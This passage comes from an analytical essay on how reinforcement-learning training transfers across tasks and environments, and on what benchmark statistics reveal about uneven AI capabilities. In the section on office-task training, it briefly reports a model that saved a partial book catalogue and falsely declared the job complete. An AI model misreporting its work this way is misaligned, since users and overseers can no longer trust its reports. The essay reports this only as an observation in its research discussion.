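Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper that Cheng, Hao and colleagues discuss, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies the base model didn't reach even with extensive sampling, especially on tasks where the base model was weak. Duration can't be the only factor, because pass@256 in the experiment by Yue and colleagues kept falling as training went on. Model size and the kind of task also matter. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that their 7B base model overtook the trained model on AIME 2024 at 64 attempts, but their 32B base model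 never did. On zebra puzzles, training let models of both sizes solve a wider range of problems.

In 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave their models 1,024 attempts per problem. The number of problems Qwen solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30 on AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025, but these changes are too small to mean much. The changes were larger on BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes to their targets. After training only on mathematics, Qwen solved 51 of 100 BoxNet problems at least once, up from 34, and Gemma solved 30, up from 16. On one of these problems, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749.

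Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.29%, so training may have created a new ability or made a very rare success at least 250 times as common. Sampling can't distinguish between the two, and the difference hardly matters to someone using the model.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues think that training mostly changes which strategy a model picks. They compared Qwen's answers before and after training, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16, but some of those methods may not be new, since a method the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. In their mathematical model, training favours strategies that worked on the training problems, so performance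 on another task improves if those strategies suit it and falls if they don't. Performance can fall even in a domain that the training covered. One coding problem required adding up the differences between as many as 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after training that included code, it never did, because every program it wrote was too slow.

If Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, developers' choice of environments could still cause most of the unevenness that people notice, since users usually want the first attempt to work. Environments would determine which of the pretrained model's abilities become reliable, so the bottleneck claim would hold only in domains where that model already succeeds occasionally. If reinforcement learning can also add abilities, the claim would apply more widely,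 because new environments could improve performance even in domains where the pretrained model always fails.

This suggests a quick check developers can run before building an environment for a weak domain. If a model rarely drafts a good contract on the first attempt but almost always produces at least one in 256 attempts, training on that task will probably help. The check needs a strict grader, because a lenient one would mistakenly pass at least one of 256 bad drafts.

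### From small open models to the frontier

Most of these models have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Stronger models transferred more in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, so frontier models may transfer more still. But a frontier model has already trained on mathematics, code and much else, and has learned to answer in the right format and check its work. It can't learn those things again from more mathematics, so the easy gains from transfer may already have been made before a laboratory decides whether to build environments for law.

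Another weakness is that the experiments rely heavily on Qwen. Cheng, Hao and colleagues describe studies in which random or even incorrect rewards substantially improved Qwen's reasoning scores, while other model families benefited much less. The mathematics may therefore contribute little to Qwen's gains after mathematics training. Researchers could subtract this effect by including a run with random rewards.

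Experiments on small models can refute sweeping claims. Training on mathematics can improve coding and planning, so not every skill needs its own environment. It can also leave a model very bad at zebra puzzles, so a model that reasons well in one domain doesn't necessarily reason well in all of them. The experiments can't show how strongly training would transfer in a model like Astra, or whether it would help or hurt a particular kind of office work. Almost all the tests also end with a single answer, unlike most office work.

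## Controlled experiments: training agents in one environment and testing them in another

An agent that shops online has to choose a search, read the results, open a product page and decide whether to go back. A bad early choice can spoil everything after it. Researchers can't learn how well this kind of skill transfers from experiments with single answers, so they train a model in one interactive environment and test it in others. In the toy model with three domains, this measures the transfer table T one column at a time.

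### Four environments and widespread losses

Liu and colleagues, working at Meta, used four text environments. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a description. In ALFWorld, it does household chores with commands such as "open fridge". SciWorld uses similar commands in a laboratory, but it allows more actions and its experiments take several stages. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target and can get it permanently stuck.

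The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment for 150 steps, tested it in all four, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They started from the version they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations, since the model couldn't get going in SciWorld without them. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
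| None of them yet | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every model improved a lot in the environment it was trained in and got worse in the other three. In runs that started from a version without the demonstrations and left out SciWorld, four of the six scores in other environments fell and two rose slightly. Most of the transfer entries in T are therefore negative here. For example, a developer that built only a household simulator would end up with an agent that was worse at shopping.

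The demonstrations, which covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld but not Sokoban, changed which skills the agent kept. Training in WebShop cut the ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 10.8% without the demonstrations, but only from 21.9% to 17.0% with them. The Sokoban score barely changed without the demonstrations (12.5% to 12.8%) but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with them. So a developer can protect performance in a domain by including some examples of it before reinforcement learning, but performance in the domains left out may fall more.

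### What predicted the damage

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that predict how well an agent trained in it retains its other skills, and settled on two. One is how much information the agent has to read, which they measured by the average number of characters in each state. The other is planning complexity, which they measured by the average number of steps the starting model took, counting every failed attempt as the maximum of 50.

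| Trained in | Characters per state | Average steps | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

Training in the two environments that combine long states with long attempts harmed performance in other environments the least. The proposed explanation is that an agent with a lot to read must learn to pick out what matters, and one with a long task must learn to split it up, and both skills are useful almost anywhere.

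However, the planning measure mostly reflects difficulty. At a 14% success rate, an average of 44 steps implies that the successful Sokoban attempts took only about 7 steps each, with the failures making up the rest. The four environments also rank in the same order on this measure as on the starting model's failure rate. Difficulty for this model therefore fits the results as well as the need for a long plan does. With only four environments, many other properties would fit too.

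Training on household chores in ALFWorld lowered the agent's score on SciWorld's laboratory tasks to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, lowered it only to 13.0%, even though chores look like much better preparation for laboratory work. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism and similar wording are not the main factors. Their version of Sokoban lists the coordinates of every wall and object, which gives the agent about twice as much to read as ALFWorld does, and one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

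But the Sokoban model had also learned less, gaining 36 points in its own environment compared with 61 for ALFWorld, so it may have forgotten less because training had changed it less. To check, the researchers trained in Sokoban for 300 steps, until the gain reached 68 points. The model still did better on WebShop than the one trained in ALFWorld, scoring 36.9% compared with 30.5%. The overall ranking of the environments also stayed the same, but the Sokoban model lost its advantage on SciWorld's laboratory tasks, scoring 9.7% compared with 10.0%.

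### Adding distractions

A correlation across four environments is weak evidence, so Liu and colleagues also changed the amount of information directly. In about half of the training rollouts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw. The description of a household scene might include a wall painted blue, or a monitor that shows a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

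Across both starting versions of the model, there are 15 scores from environments the model hadn't trained in. Compared with ordinary training, adding distractions raised 11 of these scores, lowered 3 and left 1 unchanged, with an average gain of 2.8 points. After training in Sokoban, for example, the WebShop score was 24.8% with the distractions and 15.0% without them. After training in WebShop, the ALFWorld score was 25.8% with them and 17.0% without. That ALFWorld score was the only one of the 15 to end up above its level before training, so the distractions mostly reduced the losses that training caused in other environments.

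This is the best evidence in the study that an environment's design matters separately from its subject, since the subject didn't change. However, the agent also sees some text from WebShop, one of the tests, in a shopping page on a household monitor.

Another simple training choice had a larger effect in some cases. The models in these experiments wrote out their reasoning before each action. Turning this off during training in ALFWorld lowered the WebShop score from 30.5% to 1.0%. The ALFWorld score dropped much less, from 82.5% to 73.2%, and in the version without demonstrations it rose slightly. A developer that tested its agent only on household chores could easily miss the drop on WebShop. Some Sokoban scores, however, improved without the reasoning.

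### Small average gains and large exceptions

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar experiment with two Qwen2.5 models and got a more encouraging result. They used WebShop and ALFWorld, plus SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving around a simple grid world).

The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Its transfer strength is therefore about 8% (3.4 divided by 41.5), compared with about 7% for the 3-billion-parameter model. In the toy model, 8% transfer would shrink a 10-point gap between a trained domain and a neglected one to 9.2 points. If transfer were this weak in the largest models, developers' choice of environments would explain a great deal of the unevenness in agents'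 capabilities.

It's unclear why these models mostly improved while the Llama model mostly got worse. The model families differ, and the Llama model had already been trained in several of the test environments, so it had more skill to lose there.

Some individual effects were also much larger than the averages. Training in SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine, raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. Before this training, the agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. SearchQA taught it to search for the important details, which also helps when shopping.

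Training in BabyAI cut the same score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list and struggled without it in WebShop. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. The 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after training in BabyAI, so the same environment can evidently teach different habits to different models.

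Skills carried over much better from easier to harder tasks within the same environment. Training the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its success rate on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. A developer with a good environment may therefore not need tasks at every level of difficulty, but can't count on much improvement outside that environment.

Adding a second environment also did little harm to performance in the first. After the 7B model had trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.5% in TextCraft and 86.3% in WebShop, compared with 86.5% in WebShop before the TextCraft training. Training on all five environments together gave good results in all of them. If this holds for larger models, developers can fix weak spots by adding the missing environments without losing much performance elsewhere.

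### Office tasks that improved coding

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for broad transfer. It comes from Surge AI, a company that sells environments. The company trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files, web pages and a command line, but no software engineering. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use, and a program then checks the resulting files against a list of criteria.

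The model first imitated 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6, and then did reinforcement learning on the same tasks. These are its success rates, in per cent:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New office tasks of the same kind | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long jobs across many applications) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
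| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing and extending code) | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to about 42 more tasks solved out of 731. It is about a third of the gain on new office tasks, a much larger share than the 8% in the experiment by Xi and colleagues, though points on different tests aren't equivalent.

On those 731 coding tasks, the model looked things up about as often after training as before, but the share of retrieved material that it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Its code changes shrank from an average of 416 added lines to 112. It ran a formal test of the code in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%, although no office task had included instructions to test code.

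Similar changes appeared in the office work. In one task, the original model saved a partial catalogue of 44 books, read its own file back and declared the job complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors before it continued. In one coding task, the original model ran into an outdated test and restored the behaviour it had been told to change. The trained model recognized that the test was outdated. Checking the work against the original request helps in both kinds of task.

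The cause of the habit is less clear. The demonstrations came from a different model, which may already have had good habits, and the experiment had no comparison model trained only by imitation or only by reinforcement learning. Part of the reward also didn't depend on the quality of the result. An attempt that met only 20% of the criteria could still get a reward of 0.40 if it made at least six tool calls, used several different tools and finished normally. This probably taught the model to keep trying, which can raise scores on many tests without any new skill. But it wouldn't explain why the model tested its code more.

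The 9.6-point gain on Toolathlon is less impressive than it looks, because the training tasks reused some of that benchmark's tool software. All the results also come from one training run, and a repeat might not reproduce the 2.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2 in particular. Surge AI also benefits if customers believe that its environments teach general skills. The paper does report that the benefit from its 363 tasks was limited, since a second pass through them brought no improvement and a third made the model worse.

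An earlier study from the same company, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of the demonstrations. It used reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, in the customer support department of a simulated computer-parts shop. The simulation has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies. After training once on each of 1,000 tasks, the model passed 36.8% of new tasks in the shop, up from 25.4%. Its score also rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-Bench and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon.

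Some Toolathlon tasks, such as grading students' assignments, are very different from selling computer parts. But all the outside tests in this study, like the training, required the model to call tools, so some of the gain may come from handling tools more reliably in general.

The paper attributes the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. But Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second model in a cheaper or less realistic version of the shop, so the experiment can't show that any of these was necessary. The Sokoban results are a reason to doubt that realism was necessary.

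### From games to reasoning problems

Games are a useful extreme case because being good at a game like Snake has little practical use. If training on games improves an agent's performance on other tasks, the subject of an environment can't be all that matters.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks that show the board as a grid of text symbols. They then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a set of puzzles in algebra, graphs, geometry and other areas with answers that a program can check. For comparison, they used the same method to train separate copies of the model on 100 mathematics problems and 100 coding problems. The original model solved 56.0% of the puzzles. Training on code raised this to 59.0%, on mathematics to 62.3% and on games to 63.5%.

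The result suggests that games can be at least as good as mathematics for this purpose, but the setup favoured games because the mathematics and coding runs reused the same 100 problems repeatedly, while a game produces a new situation each time. Games also outperformed mathematics by only 1.2 points. The stated margin of error, from 0.4 to 2.0 points, accounts for the choice of test problems but not for chance variation in a single training run.

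Training on games improved the model's scores on short logic problems, but not measurably on contest mathematics or software engineering. Its contest mathematics score was 78.6% before training and 78.4% after. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of code repair, its score fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on a large part of SWE-Bench Pro it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Either coding change could easily be due to chance. Surge AI's office tasks did seem to help with software engineering, but the model trained on them is about 30 times larger, so the tasks may not be the only reason.

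In *Play to Generalize* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter model on simple arcade games such as Snake improved its performance on tests of reasoning about images. Training on two games worked better than training on either alone.

*SPIRAL* (2025) tests whether training on competitive games improves mathematics and general reasoning. It gives the untrained model worked examples, so that the model is less likely to fail just because it answers in the wrong format.

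Rewarding an agent for winning a game can encourage both skills that are useful elsewhere, such as thinking several moves ahead, and tricks that work only in that game. *Stratagem* (2026) adds a reward for reasoning that is abstract enough to apply outside the game. It reports substantial improvements in mathematics and coding, with the largest in competition mathematics. If rewarding different reasoning in the same games changes how much transfers, then developers' choice of what to reward matters as well as their choice of game.

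### More environments for the same amount of training

A developer can expand training by making more attempts at each task, writing more tasks for an existing environment or building new environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that the first two mainly improve skill under one set of rules, and that only new environments teach an agent to adapt to new rules. The WebShop results fit this argument well, since practice on easy tasks improved performance on hard tasks far more than it improved performance in other environments. The results from the computer-parts shop are harder to reconcile with it, because training in that one environment, which had many varied tasks, improved results on several outside tests.

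To test the effect of number, one has to hold the total amount of training fixed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, did this with 200 visual puzzles and games. They reserved 30 for testing and gave every model the same 7,680 training samples, however many environments these came from. The scores of a 4-billion-parameter model in the 30 unseen environments were:

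| Training environments | Tasks with one answer | Tasks with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen for variety and compatibility | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training on all 170 environments was no better than training on a random 30 for the single-answer tasks, and on the longer tasks both were worse than no training at all. This could be because each environment gets only about 45 samples when there are 170, compared with 256 when there are 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training on some environments may have been incomplete, and they leave larger amounts of training to future work. The experiment shows that adding environments can fail to help when the amount of training is fixed, but it doesn't show whether adding them would help with more training.

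To choose the best 30, they had a language model break down agents' attempts into abilities, such as finding the target on a board. They then added environments one at a time, each time picking the one with the highest value of

new abilities covered − similarity to those already chosen − conflict with those already chosen

In Shu and Wei's theory, two environments conflict, or have negative coupling, when they push the model's weights in roughly opposite directions. When the researchers left conflict out of the formula, the scores dropped to 18.5 and 6.8, hardly different from those of a random choice, so variety alone wasn't enough.

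The conflicts didn't come mainly from the rules of the games. The researchers made text versions of the same environments and compared models trained on one environment each with a single model trained on a mixture of all of them. Mixing lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 in the text versions and from 48.4 to 43.2 in the visual versions, which had the same rules.

More environments have helped in other experiments, though these are harder to interpret. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from no training environments to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. If the amount of training also grew, some of the improvement came from extra practice. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 artificial coding problems, spread over four kinds of task, with 25,000 real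 contest problems. Training on the artificial problems led to better scores on mathematics tests, even though there were fewer of them. The two sets also differ in other ways, so variety may not be the only cause.

### What has to carry over

Training in one environment should help an agent with other tasks when the behaviour it rewards also succeeds in those tasks. For example, choosing good search terms is useful in both a search engine and an online shop, and checking the result against the request is useful in both a spreadsheet and a code repository. Picking from a list of actions is useful only in environments that provide such a list.

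This would also explain why difficulty and distractions seem to help, since they make it harder for an agent to earn rewards with a shortcut that works in only one environment. Realism would matter mainly because it makes agents practise what real jobs require. The interface would matter a great deal, since an agent can't carry out a good plan if it doesn't know which commands are valid. This account fits most of the results, but only the distraction experiment tested any part of it by changing one feature while keeping the subject the same.

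If this is right, counting environments by subject is a poor way to predict what a model will be good at. A laboratory with no coding tasks could improve its model's coding by building office tasks that penalize careless work. Two laboratories could build the same number of legal environments and get models with very different legal skills, because one grader rewards checking every clause and the other rewards a confident tone. Developers' choices would still shape what models are good at, but many of the important choices would be about graders, interfaces and difficulty, which are much less visible than subject.

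A direct test would be to train agents in two versions of one office environment. In one, an agent would lose its reward if it left an error it could have found by checking. In the other, the grader would ignore such errors. If only the agents trained in the first version then tested their code more often, the difference would be due to the grader, because the subject, tools and amount of training would be the same.

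## Statistics of benchmark scores: one general ability or many separate ones

Outsiders can't retrain a frontier model on spreadsheets alone to see how its coding changes, but they can study its test scores. A model's mathematics score is a fairly good guide to its coding score. It would be a poor guide if every skill came only from its own environments and each laboratory picked its domains independently. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

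### Extracting a common factor from three benchmarks

Suppose many models have taken three tests, in mathematics, coding and office work. First, put the tests on the same footing: subtract each test's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model. Then calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. These numbers are invented:

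| | Mathematics | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Office work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Principal-component analysis first finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is called the first component. Here its weights are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50, and its variance is 2.21. Each standardized score has a variance of 1, for a total of 3, so the first component explains 74% of the total variance. If the tests were unrelated, no component could explain more than a third.

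The second component is the weighted sum of scores that explains as much of the remaining variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.36 for mathematics, 0.36 for coding and −0.86 for office work, and it explains 20% of the variance. A model scores high on it when it is better at mathematics and coding than you would expect from its office work. The third component, the difference between mathematics and coding, explains the last 7%.

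The first step, standardizing the scores, removes each benchmark's average. If every model's office score fell by 20 points, the standardized scores and the components would stay the same. This method can show that some models are unusually weak at office work compared with others, but not that all of them are bad at it.

### Epoch's two components

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to real scores from late 2025 and earlier. The first component explains about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, down to 0.19 for Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Epoch also ran the analysis on random data of the same shape for comparison. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

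The second component has positive weights for agent tests, such as OSWorld, where a model operates a computer, and negative weights for some vision tests and for FrontierMath Tier 4. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

Most of the causes that could make a domain hard affect all competing laboratories, so a difference between their models' profiles suggests that the companies made different choices. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models of that period were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that this weakness didn't last. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic closed the gap with mathematics environments or with better models in general.

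Missing data is also a weak point in the statistics. Many models have scores on only some of the tests, and Epoch filled in each missing score from the five nearest neighbours in the data. This could make models look more alike than they are.

### What the Capabilities Index can and can't show

Epoch's Capabilities Index also assumes a single general ability. It uses the formula

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

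C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. The function σ is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

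Now suppose every laboratory has neglected law. All the models do badly on a law benchmark, and the fit gives that benchmark a high difficulty, D. It would give the same D if law were simply hard to learn, so neglect by the whole industry is easy to mistake for difficulty.

Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, each scaled to match its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics is as good at mathematics as expected for a model with a general score of 160. Astra scores 164 in software engineering and 166 overall, so it is slightly worse at software than its overall score would predict. These scores don't show whether Astra is worse at software than at mathematics in absolute terms.

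*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that current benchmarks are heavily skewed toward abilities that models have already mastered and hardly measure others, such as episodic memory and emotional intelligence. If this is right, benchmark scores leave out many of the domains where performance is most likely to depart from the common factor.

### A common factor without any transfer

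Set transfer to zero in the toy model with three domains. Let the laboratory double its budget with each generation and always split it the same way. The gains are:

| Generation | Mathematics | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Second | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Third | 40 | 40 | 8 |

The three columns correlate perfectly, and one component explains 100% of the variance. But training in one domain never helped another, and law is as neglected in the third generation as in the first.

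Epoch calls a world "contingent" if developers have to do separate work for each ability but do all of it. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, and developers can only raise or lower that. Epoch says benchmark scores look much the same in both. The industry looks something like the contingent world, because budgets have grown, customers want models that do many things, and some start-ups sell environments to more than one laboratory. Larger models trained with more compute also score higher on many benchmarks at once, perhaps because they learn more from every environment. Like separate work on each ability, this isn't transfer between environments.

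Comparing models released years apart exaggerates the correlations further. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, which rises over the years and has a variance of 3, and a part specific to the domain, with a variance of 1. Two tests then have a correlation of 3/4, or 0.75. Among models released within a few months of each other, the general part might have a variance of only 0.25, which would lower the correlation to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The scores from METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher.

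A fairer comparison would use models of similar age and compute from different companies. Epoch suggests another test, which is whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that nobody has trained for. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR's own measure expresses ability in human working time. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, on which it has an even chance of success. METR fits the curve

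log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the horizon. On METR's tasks β is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A model's time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the model works, and it averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So even within software, a model can consistently succeed on some tasks and consistently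 fail on others that take people about as long.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons from existing data, including nine benchmarks. In July 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, contest mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. The median doubling time was about four months. The horizon for contest mathematics doubled in about three months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving, which METR measured by a different method, took about 20 months.

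Computer use was improving about as fast as software, but from a lower starting point. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling.

Poor environments may not be the main reason for that delay. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which are a problem of perception or tools. But models were about as weak on WebArena, where they could read the page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicks can't be the only cause.

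METR points out that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, so developers can easily raise the results with reinforcement learning. The same properties make a domain cheap to turn into a training environment, so the similar growth rates may reflect which domains were compared rather than one general ability. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from the comparison. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

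ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the software data to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is too little to eliminate a 50-fold gap.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) raises a more serious problem. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, they found that difficulty barely rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the 2025 gap between computer use and software fell within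 that 2-to-30-minute range. If computer-use tasks follow the same curve, which remains untested, computer use was much less far behind than a 50-fold gap suggests.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and in November 2026 it found that models were still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

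### Measuring jaggedness against people

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring the unevenness itself. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one superhuman skill can't outweigh all the others. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, J. A model with the same z on every task has an index of 0, whether it performs better or worse than people.

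Their worked example uses two tasks:

| | Contest mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and its scores are more even because it improved more on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, since two tasks are too few to characterize a model.

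The limit on z can reverse the answer. Suppose a model's z rises from 3 to 6 in mathematics and from 0 to 1 in office work. Without a limit, J rises from 1.5 to 2.5. With a limit of 3, mathematics stays at 3 and J falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so the model appears to become more even although the gap between its two skills has widened. The profile and the index also depend on which people the model is compared with. The example uses expert performance in mathematics but the human average on the puzzles.

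Morris and colleagues also suggest that developers calculate these measures at several stages of training. They think reinforcement learning with checkable rewards may increase jaggedness. A laboratory could use J to check how much of the unevenness existed after pretraining and how much appeared during reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues leave such measurements to future work.

### No common unit of capability

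Gregory Lewis (2026) thinks none of these scales measures what people want to know. In *General capability*, Lewis argues that a score can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to call them 50% better.

More sophisticated measures have the same problem. In Epoch's index, the logistic curve determines how many units of capability lie between scores of 27% and 88%. Other curves can fit benchmark data equally well and would give different distances. Time horizons have a natural unit, hours, but if capability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. Lewis also notes that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the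 time, so a trend in measured capability may partly reflect changes in test design.

The choice of scale can decide whether a weak domain is catching up. Here are OpenAI's own scores for its last two models again:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 64.9 | 56.2 |
| Gap in log-odds | 3.10 | 4.05 |

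Scores in office work rose by more percentage points than scores in mathematics. But mathematics' lead grew in log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, because its failure rate fell sevenfold while the failure rate in office work fell by less than a third. Both scales are valid, and Epoch's formula uses log-odds while most newspaper charts use percentages.

Some claims about uneven capabilities are meaningful despite Lewis's objection. If one company's model beats a rival at office work and loses to it at mathematics, rescaling either set of scores can't remove the reversal, as long as higher scores still mean better performance. If such reversals are larger than chance would produce, a single ability can't explain all the scores. Epoch's second component reflects differences of this kind. But the claim that a model is worse at law than at mathematics needs an outside reference,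 such as the performance of lawyers and mathematicians, and the answer will depend on which ones are chosen.

### Is the gap growing?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones like code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". On the most open-ended coding sessions, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time in April 2026.

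The rise is decent evidence that models are improving at some kinds of judgment. The level is weaker evidence, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had room to improve, and another Claude model did the judging in both measurements. The evidence also comes only from engineering and AI research. An open-ended coding session may start with a vague problem, but it usually ends with code that either runs or doesn't. Anthropic says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

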